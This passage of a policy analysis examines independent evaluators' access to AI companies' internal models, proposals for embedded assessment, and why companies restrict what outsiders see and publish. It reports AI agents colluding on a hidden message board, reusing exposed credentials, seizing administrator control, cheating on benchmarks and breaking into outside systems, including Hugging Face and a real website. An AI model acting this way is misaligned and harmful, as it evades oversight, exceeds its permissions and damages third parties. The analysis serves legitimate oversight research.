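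The letter sets fairly strict conditions for independence. A company shouldn't own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie the evaluator's pay to its findings. The evaluator should control its own text and be able to reach the company's board without going through management. Companies could remove information to protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, but only within a limited time. Companies should also use several evaluators and let them disclose where they disagree.

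The letter cites AEF-1, the standard that Transluce is using at OpenAI, as an example of such terms, and counts METR's spring report among the standard's early adopters. That exercise allowed silent exits and unmarked redactions, so following AEF-1 evidently doesn't guarantee everything the letter asks for. The signatories wrote that far more work was necessary.

One of their conditions is that evaluators be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and have funding that continues even if a company dislikes the results. This would help an evaluator that depends on fees more than it would help METR, which charges nothing but can't work unless a company lets it in. If Anthropic refused METR access to its training records, METR couldn't get them from anyone else.

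Charnock and colleagues suggest that once evaluators have access, the company should grant any additional request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse. If it refuses, it should tell the evaluator why. With a list of approved materials, by contrast, the evaluator has to justify each new request. Charnock and colleagues also want the company to publish a response to each assessment, with a plan for the recommendations it accepts and regular reports on its progress.

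Finding enough people to do all this may be difficult. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on them, and the alignment of the models. If each area needed four people, five companies would need 60 evaluators working all year. For comparison, METR's acceleration study used about two and a half full-time staff, and Apollo sent six people to OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum also describes outside assessment as relatively new.

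Outside oversight requires people who understand how companies train these models, and most of those people work for the companies. Evaluators could hire some of them, but would then have to manage conflicts of interest arising from their friendships and shares in the companies they left. Evaluators could also have AI do more of the reading, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. However, Charnock and colleagues consider the agents in that investigation often unreliable, so for now this saves less labour than it might seem to.

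These shortages are a reason to begin with the companies and questions that matter most, but a weaker reason to keep evaluators out altogether, because people learn to assess AI companies largely by doing it. METR's staff had much more experience by November than in February.

### Would the proposals have helped before the July 2026 attack?

The Hugging Face intrusion is a hard test for all three proposals because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the attack, only a few of its staff used it, and it was misbehaving while still in training. The primer came out more than a year before the attack. METR's proposal and Apollo's principles came out afterwards, so testing them means asking what would have happened if OpenAI had adopted them by May 2026, when its agents started using the message board.

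Under the primer, OpenAI would have tested the prototype for scheming before letting researchers use it, and would have given a government agency a system card. The agency would then have known the model existed, which apparently no outsider did. But the agency would have had no power to stop OpenAI from using the model, and a card written before the problems appeared would have given it little reason to object. An outsider on the Overseeing Board might have been able to do more, depending on how much authority OpenAI gave the board.

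The scheming test might also have missed the danger. The agents in July were mostly trying to cheat on a benchmark, and in OpenAI's later experiments their tendency to break into other systems depended heavily on the instructions and software around them. The primer's checks apply when a company starts using a model, so they could have come too late for the agents that reached the internet during training in May.

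The primer's proposals for the company's own staff might have helped more. When an alert pointed to the hacking test on 27 June, on-call employees advised that the test did not need to stop. An Internal Deployment Team responsible for enforcing rules on internal use could have made that decision instead. It is unclear whether the team would have decided differently, but someone with the authority to stop the test would have considered it.

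The usefulness of METR's proposal would have depended largely on timing. The spring pilot ended on 16 March, and METR planned to repeat it late in the year, so on that schedule no assessor would have been looking in May or June. If METR had returned every three months, its next month-long window would have run from about 16 May to 16 June. METR would probably have asked OpenAI for recent incidents. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet by a forbidden route, and METR could have asked about that if OpenAI had recorded it as an incident.

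METR could then have warned OpenAI privately before the attack. The public would have learned of it much later, because the spring report came out nine weeks after its window closed. With the same delay, a summer report would have come out in mid-August, a month after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Apollo Research's plan would have had the best chance of bringing in an outsider early enough. As Apollo argues, a test of the finished model would have come too late. An evaluator already at OpenAI in May, with access to the prototype's training records, could have seen agents asking each other for help and using other people's exposed credentials.

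That conclusion assumes that OpenAI would have given the evaluator the right model. It might not have, even with good intentions, since its own staff had trouble keeping track of that family of models. If OpenAI had selected the models, as it does in its pilot with Apollo, Apollo could have spent all of June studying the wrong ones.

Apollo's definition of subversion would have covered only some of the warning signs. Agents that took administrator control of an internal service were fairly clearly defeating a safeguard. An agent that copied a hidden program to earn a reward was cheating, but an evaluator looking strictly for subversion might have disregarded it, even though the same habit later contributed to the attack.

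If Apollo had found the problem and reported it in the last week of June, it could have told OpenAI to stop the test but could not have made it do so. The procedure that Charnock and colleagues recommend would have been useful in that case. It would have made a named senior employee accountable for responding to the evaluator's findings and sent a serious or unresolved concern to the board or a similar body, which at OpenAI would be the Safety and Security Committee. The committee would have had two weeks before the break-in if it had heard at the time of the alert on 27 June, or six days if it had heard only after responders found the compromised service on 5 July. Both periods are short, but ordering a pause in one test doesn't take long once the right people know about the problem.

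A much simpler proposal needs no evaluators. Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public* that companies should be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. Anyone could then examine the models speeding up AI development. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on the company's capability index from late February to late September 2026. At the recent pace, that is roughly two months of progress.

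Brinton's rule would have kept OpenAI's researchers from using the prototype in their work. It might not have prevented the attack, which happened during a test, because companies have to test a model before deciding whether to release it. The rule would also push companies to release models early. OpenAI kept Astra in restricted research environments in August because of its hacking abilities. Under the rule, it would have had to either stop using Astra for research or offer it to everyone.

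### Access that a company can't withdraw

The proposals from Apollo and METR mostly depend on companies agreeing to them, and a company that agrees can later change its mind. Gyges considers this disqualifying in METR's case. OpenAI's November agreements, which Mowshowitz saw as an apparent retreat from Altman's promise, are a milder example of this problem.

A public commitment does make it harder for a company to withdraw access. If Anthropic sent METR's team home after a critical report, journalists and investors would ask why, and staff who care about safety might object. Leaders of other companies, including Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, have also expressed general support for embedded evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues, which makes it a little harder for any one company to be the exception. But this pressure is weakest when a company has found something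 alarming and is in a close race with its competitors, which is also when access matters most. A company can also keep the evaluators but answer fewer of their questions.

Other industries solve this by law. Charnock and colleagues cite American rules that provide for on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers, where inspectors don't depend on a company's goodwill for continued access. Under similar rules, AI companies could still negotiate over how to protect their secrets, but not over whether to allow inspections.

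Illinois has taken a step in this direction with SB 315, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks. This goes further than California or New York because it makes outside review mandatory. However, the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether the company followed its own framework rather than whether its models are dangerous. OpenAI's prototype was in training by May 2026 and out of use by the end of July, so it could easily have been trained, used and retired between two yearly audits.

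For the longer term, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take particularly serious concerns to a government body when the company's own procedures have failed. This would give evaluators an alternative to going to the press. It would help only if the officials receiving the warning had the power to act on it, which California's emergency office currently lacks.

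## Whether security or commercial secrecy explains the limits

How much these proposals could achieve depends partly on why companies restrict outsiders now. Giving evaluators more secure offices and computers should remove most of the restrictions if companies mainly fear theft, but evaluators could still be unable to publish much if companies mainly fear competitors.

### Examining, learning and publishing

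People often use "access" for three different permissions: to examine an internal model, to see how the company trained and used it, and to publish the findings. A company can grant an evaluator any of these without the others.

Transluce can send requests to an internal-only model at OpenAI but can't publish the results. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the prototype's reasoning but couldn't send it requests, and their agreement didn't cover how OpenAI had trained it. At Anthropic, METR saw training records but could publish little of what it learned from them. METR didn't use the unreleased models, but Brinsa reports that it never asked to.

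METR had one permission involving Anthropic's internal models but lacked another, so the complaint that it "had no access" is only partly right. The three limits may not all have the same motive.

### What each explanation predicts

| Limit | If the company mainly fears theft or misuse | If the company mainly fears competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Examining a model | Strict for remote access, looser on company machines | Strict for models that rivals don't know about |
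| Seeing how the company trained and used it | Loose for vetted people on company premises | Strict for training methods and computing power, even on the premises |
| Publishing | The company removes details that would help an attacker | The company removes details that would help a rival, for as long as they are valuable |

Either security or commercial secrecy could explain why a company still limits what evaluators publish after they start working on its machines, because thieves can read a public report as easily as rivals can. The material the company removes is better evidence of its motive.

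Suppose an evaluator learns that a company's monitor ignores very long commands, and also that the company has found a way to train models with half the usual computing power. A company worried about attackers would remove the first finding, at least until its engineers had fixed the monitor. A company worried about competitors would remove the second and keep it out for years. (A company might well remove both, which is part of the difficulty.)

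### The case for security

Evaluators can be easier to break into than the companies they evaluate. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own from that spring. In March, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud computer through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login, which left the agents open to anyone on the internet for several days. An intruder asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that lets software use a developer's models, and then used public models on METR's account for three weeks.

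The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it. The theft was also harder to notice because METR routinely used models very heavily and saw strange errors when testing them before release.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to the newest models. The hackers used agents to search its systems for flaws and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its database of transcripts, which was supposed to contain only material from public models but also included some from private models. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed that part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered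 the flaw.

METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. But it called both incidents near misses, and a company could reasonably hesitate before giving a small nonprofit access to its best model. Someone who broke into METR might reach models from several companies. Evaluators also often need versions with the safeguards removed, which are probably the versions a criminal would most want.

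A thief who targeted an evaluator typically couldn't take the model itself, though, because the evaluator sends requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. METR's account of the sensitive data it handles includes keys, transcripts and confidential information, but not model weights. The company can cancel a stolen key, but it can't recover a stolen transcript or training secret.

Outside tests can also go wrong without any intruder. On 4 August, two weeks after it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the limits of tests run by two outside groups. One of them, the UK's AISI, was testing models in simulated networks and had deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools. It identified 19 events in which models exceeded the limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another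 developer's models. In one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a login token that the other developer's agent had left in public view.

Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company, meant to keep its tests off the internet but misconfigured them. The name it invented for a fictional target happened to belong to a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. In a similar case, a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for letting Meta's Muse Spark model reach the internet and exploit a flaw at another company, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

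These incidents give companies a good reason to be careful about where outsiders run hacking tests with safeguards off. OpenAI responded roughly as a company worried about security should, by planning to review how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what isolation and monitoring it expects from testers.

The incidents at AISI and Irregular are a weaker argument for keeping such tests in-house. AISI started its evaluation on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI's own agents had been using their improvised message board for around two months before they broke into Hugging Face. The scale was very different, so the two cases aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI can hardly argue that models are always safer in its own test environment. The incidents are also no reason to stop an evaluator from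 reading training records in OpenAI's offices.

### Keeping a model's existence quiet

The security argument also covers information that seems harmless, such as whether a model exists. In its January 2025 post on internal models, METR conceded in a footnote that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret provides "some degree of security through obscurity". Thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of. METR compared disclosing dangerous abilities to disclosing software flaws, which researchers don't necessarily announce immediately.

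METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows how far an evaluator may go to keep such a secret. When a company shares a non-public model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on the evaluation can see what the model writes. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews.

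METR warns its staff not to confirm even that they lack access to something. If an employee denied having models from three companies and then declined to comment on a fourth, the listener could infer that METR had the fourth company's model. The precaution makes sense, but a company that refuses METR access may benefit from METR's silence about the refusal.

This could explain why Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, since a published test score would reveal something about what the model can do. But withholding results probably gives only modest protection, because anyone capable of stealing from OpenAI or Anthropic will assume that each has something newer than its public models. OpenAI also disclosed Astra's possible hacking abilities before releasing the model, which suggests that the company doesn't rely heavily on keeping such information from thieves.

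### The case for commercial secrecy

Companies themselves have often given commercial reasons for limiting scrutiny, as Anthropic did for its redactions to METR's acceleration study. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued, however, that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

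Commercial secrecy is a serious reason to limit outside scrutiny. Unlike a stolen key, which a company can cancel, a training method can't be made secret again once competitors learn it. If the method took a year and a great deal of computing power to find, one paragraph in a public report could give competitors most of its value.

There is also a safety argument for this kind of secrecy. Amodei wanted the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. If METR had explained how Anthropic doubled its pace, other developers might have sped up too. Anthropic benefits commercially from that argument, so it is hard to know how much weight the company gives it.

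Product plans are sensitive as well. METR applies its most restricted level of confidentiality to evaluation timelines and the name of the developer it is working with. It has usually received models only a few weeks before release, so a competitor who learned that METR had started work on a new OpenAI model could make a decent guess about its release date. METR's list of easy mistakes includes revealing names in calendar entries, which people can read on the displays outside meeting rooms, and betting on prediction markets where staff may have inside knowledge from their work.

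METR's security post ranks the confidential material METR holds by sensitivity, and puts keys to unreleased models below information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. If METR's clients worried mostly about criminals getting hold of their models, one might expect the keys to come first. However, the ranking is METR's rather than its clients', and a thief could also use some of the information in the top category. Of the items in that category, release dates look the most purely commercial.

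The best independent check on companies' stated reasons is an older one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version of its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR read the passages and found the labels mostly accurate. It found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public safety label.

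METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. Commercial reasons for the redactions outnumbered security reasons four to one, and METR broadly agreed with them. Five passages from one company are a small sample. METR also didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included other information it had shared with METR privately, and information left out of a document doesn't show up as a redaction.

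### The four cases side by side

The last column is inference, because companies have rarely explained their limits in detail and may have reasons beyond those they give.

| Case | Limit | Stated reason | Explanation it seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's spring pilot | Companies could remove any non-public information | No public reason for each removal | Unclear |
| | Companies could withdraw silently | METR's need for good working relationships | Reputation |
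| Hugging Face investigation | Investigators couldn't query the prototype | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it | Security |
| | Few quotations from raw reasoning, and little about training | Intellectual property | Commercial secrecy |
| | Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response were out of scope | No clear public reason | Unclear; perhaps lack of time or legal exposure |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | It could speed up other developers | Commercial secrecy, with some security value |
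| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | None in Transluce's description of the terms | Commercial secrecy, or security through obscurity |
| | Apollo can talk freely only to approved employees | Only a general one, that the field has no standards yet | Confidentiality of either kind, or reputation |

Security best explains why investigators couldn't use the Hugging Face prototype, since OpenAI had locked its own researchers out of the model too. The limits on publication look more commercial. The investigators worked in OpenAI's offices, where the company could control what they took away, yet it still restricted what they could quote, citing intellectual property.

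Product plans can't have been the reason in that case, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. The training method is more likely to have been the secret, since OpenAI may want to use it for models it sells.

Transluce's agreement is a useful test because it already addresses many of the usual security worries. OpenAI approves the staff, who will work in its offices and on its equipment. Transluce still can't publish results on internal-only models. If OpenAI were worried only about attackers, it could remove the details they might use and let Transluce publish the rest. A ban on publishing any results about these models fits commercial secrecy better, though OpenAI might have chosen a blanket rule simply because it was easier to write.

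Security therefore seems to explain the limits on what evaluators can examine, while commercial secrecy seems to explain the limits on what they can publish. Evaluators have been able to examine more since they began working inside companies, as one would expect if security had been holding them back. The limits on what they can publish have eased less, and companies mostly give commercial reasons for those limits. The evidence for this pattern comes from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The spring pilot provides little evidence about Google and Meta because METR didn't publish those companies' reasons for removing material.

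Anthropic's October terms offer a cleaner test. They narrow the categories of information that the company can redact, but it can still redact details of models' architecture. If METR's next assessment includes the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed in November, Anthropic could probably have allowed more of it the first time. If METR has to leave it out again, the narrower categories haven't changed much in practice.

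### When one redaction serves both purposes

If a company finds a way to train models with half the usual computing power, a rival could use the method to catch up, and a hostile state with a limited supply of chips could use it to train a model it otherwise couldn't. METR warned in a January 2025 post that malicious actors may want to steal "algorithmic secrets" as well as weights, so that they can build their own models. The company could therefore truthfully cite either intellectual property or security as its reason for redacting the method.

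In October, Anthropic cited both security and commercial secrecy as reasons for withholding some information. It listed training information under commercial secrecy, but a state trying to build a dangerous model would want that information at least as much as a competitor would.

The label on a redaction is therefore weak evidence of why a company withheld the information. How long the company keeps it secret may be better evidence. A weakness in a monitor is dangerous to publish until someone fixes it, and a launch date stops being sensitive on the day of the launch. METR has published accounts of its monitoring tests at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a training method can stay valuable to rivals for years, and a hostile state might want it for just as long, so in that case the length of the secrecy doesn't show whether the motive is security or commercial advantage.

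The board committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive Transluce's complete findings, and METR read Anthropic's private risk report. OpenAI and Anthropic were evidently willing to trust a few people who had no rival product to sell. This weakens the claim that protecting security or commercial secrets requires keeping everyone out. Companies can protect most secrets by choosing readers carefully and controlling the copies.

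For a policymaker, the motive may matter less than whether someone independent has checked the redactions. In its review of the five passages, METR asked what each one covered, whether the stated reason was accurate, whether the company's interest outweighed the public's, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between METR and the company. A regulator or a second evaluator could ask the same questions about the November study, where the redactions were much larger. METR recorded Anthropic's reason for them but, Brinsa notes, didn't endorse it. METR wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

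### Time, lawyers and embarrassment

Companies have other reasons to limit outsiders, including practical ones such as the work of hosting an evaluator. Anthropic said its early collaboration with METR had required "significant science and engineering support". According to a participant, Anthropic was rebuilding the system that ran its models at the time, which made it hard to keep a model available to METR with the right access controls. The participant also said both organisations were growing so fast that their contacts kept changing.

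Outside review still takes staff time, and the employees who can answer questions about one training run are often the ones the company needs for the next. METR thanked employees at all four companies in the spring pilot for their "substantial effort". Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions for the review of the Opus 4.6 report.

An Anthropic employee once argued that strong outside audits weren't yet a real option because nobody could perform them, while a METR employee thought companies' reluctance to share was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. By late 2026 the Anthropic employee's argument was much weaker, because METR had carried out several such exercises.

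Lack of time also doesn't explain the limits on publication very well, because letting METR publish a paragraph it has already written takes less work than reviewing and removing it.

Testers sometimes get only a few days before a launch because of release schedules. Scheduling can't explain why no outsider tested the Hugging Face prototype, since it had no launch to delay. However, without a launch date, OpenAI may not have thought of inviting a tester.

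The role of legal exposure is harder to judge because companies seldom discuss it in public. OpenAI's outside lawyers hired CrowdStrike after the attack, and Anthropic's October terms let it remove legally privileged material. The Hugging Face investigators could study what the agents did but not OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response, which a court or regulator would care about most when deciding whether OpenAI had been negligent. Legal concerns may explain that restriction, but so may practical ones, since the investigators were short of time and already had more material than they could read themselves.

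Reputation clearly played some part in the spring pilot, where METR let companies withdraw quietly and sometimes left out unflattering claims. The later evidence is more mixed. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report disclosed that one of Anthropic's checks on its training tasks had failed to run for 4% of them, and that an experiment on hidden side tasks had methodological problems. Anthropic had told METR about both problems privately. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report had understated its acceleration. If Anthropic had redacted mainly to avoid embarrassment, it would probably have removed these unflattering statements first.

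There is less evidence on this point for OpenAI, though it let Wijk and colleagues publish findings that differed from its own account of the agents' goals. Readers can't see the embarrassing facts that a company removed, so this evidence makes companies look somewhat better than they are.

### No duty to let anyone in

In most places, as the American state laws show, a company doesn't need a reason to refuse outside scrutiny, although both explanations are based on the assumption that it does. It can decline to invite outside reviewers without saying whether it is worried about spies, competitors or inconvenience.

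If AI companies had to admit evaluators, as large banks have to admit examiners, security and commercial secrecy would affect only how the evaluators handled what they saw. After the Hugging Face attack, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* similarly argued for more access. The reader criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation, and wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The reader thought legislators should consider requiring such access for sufficiently severe incidents if companies wouldn't offer it voluntarily.

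The lack of a duty doesn't explain what limits a company sets once it has given an outsider access. Nothing required Anthropic to show METR its training records or to remove them from the report. Its stated concern about other developers is still the best available explanation for that choice.

### Access grew while security tightened

If security were the main obstacle, access to internal models should have become harder to get in 2026, because companies had much more reason to worry about security. OpenAI strengthened its network security after the Hugging Face attack and restricted Astra to more secure research environments. METR temporarily cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data in May, and Irregular paused its evaluations of OpenAI's models in the summer.

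Publicly reported access grew over the same period. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report using existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The spring pilot, the Hugging Face investigation and the eleven weeks at Anthropic followed. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

METR's list of updates shows the same trend. It includes two reviews of a company's safety work in 2025, both from late October. Between March and November 2026, it includes six reviews or tests of that kind, not counting METR's longer reports on the pilot, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's research. The count doesn't measure depth of access, and some of the reviews were fairly light.

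Tighter security evidently didn't prevent wider access at Anthropic and OpenAI. It may even have encouraged the move to company offices, where a company can admit an evaluator without sending a key to anyone else's computers. But the timing doesn't establish cause. The summer's incidents gave companies a reason to tighten security and also put them under pressure to allow outside scrutiny, so security and access could both have increased without either affecting the other.

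Evaluators also lose some control when they work on a company's machines instead of their own. They depend on the company for which tools they can run and what records they can keep, and the company can end the arrangement by switching off an account. At OpenAI, Transluce can use only some of its own tools.

The bigger problem is that the public record consists almost entirely of cases in which evaluators got access. Those evaluators eventually publish something, but evaluators that a company turns away usually don't, and METR's confidentiality rules discourage its staff from even confirming that they lack access. Refusals could therefore have risen throughout 2026 without much changing the public record. For example, there is no public evidence of a second round of access at Google or Meta since the spring pilot, but outsiders can't tell whether either company has refused one.

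Transluce has promised to list what it asked OpenAI for and what OpenAI declined. If the list includes any reasons OpenAI gave, outsiders could begin to count how many refusals concerned security, how many concerned competitors, and how many came with no reason.
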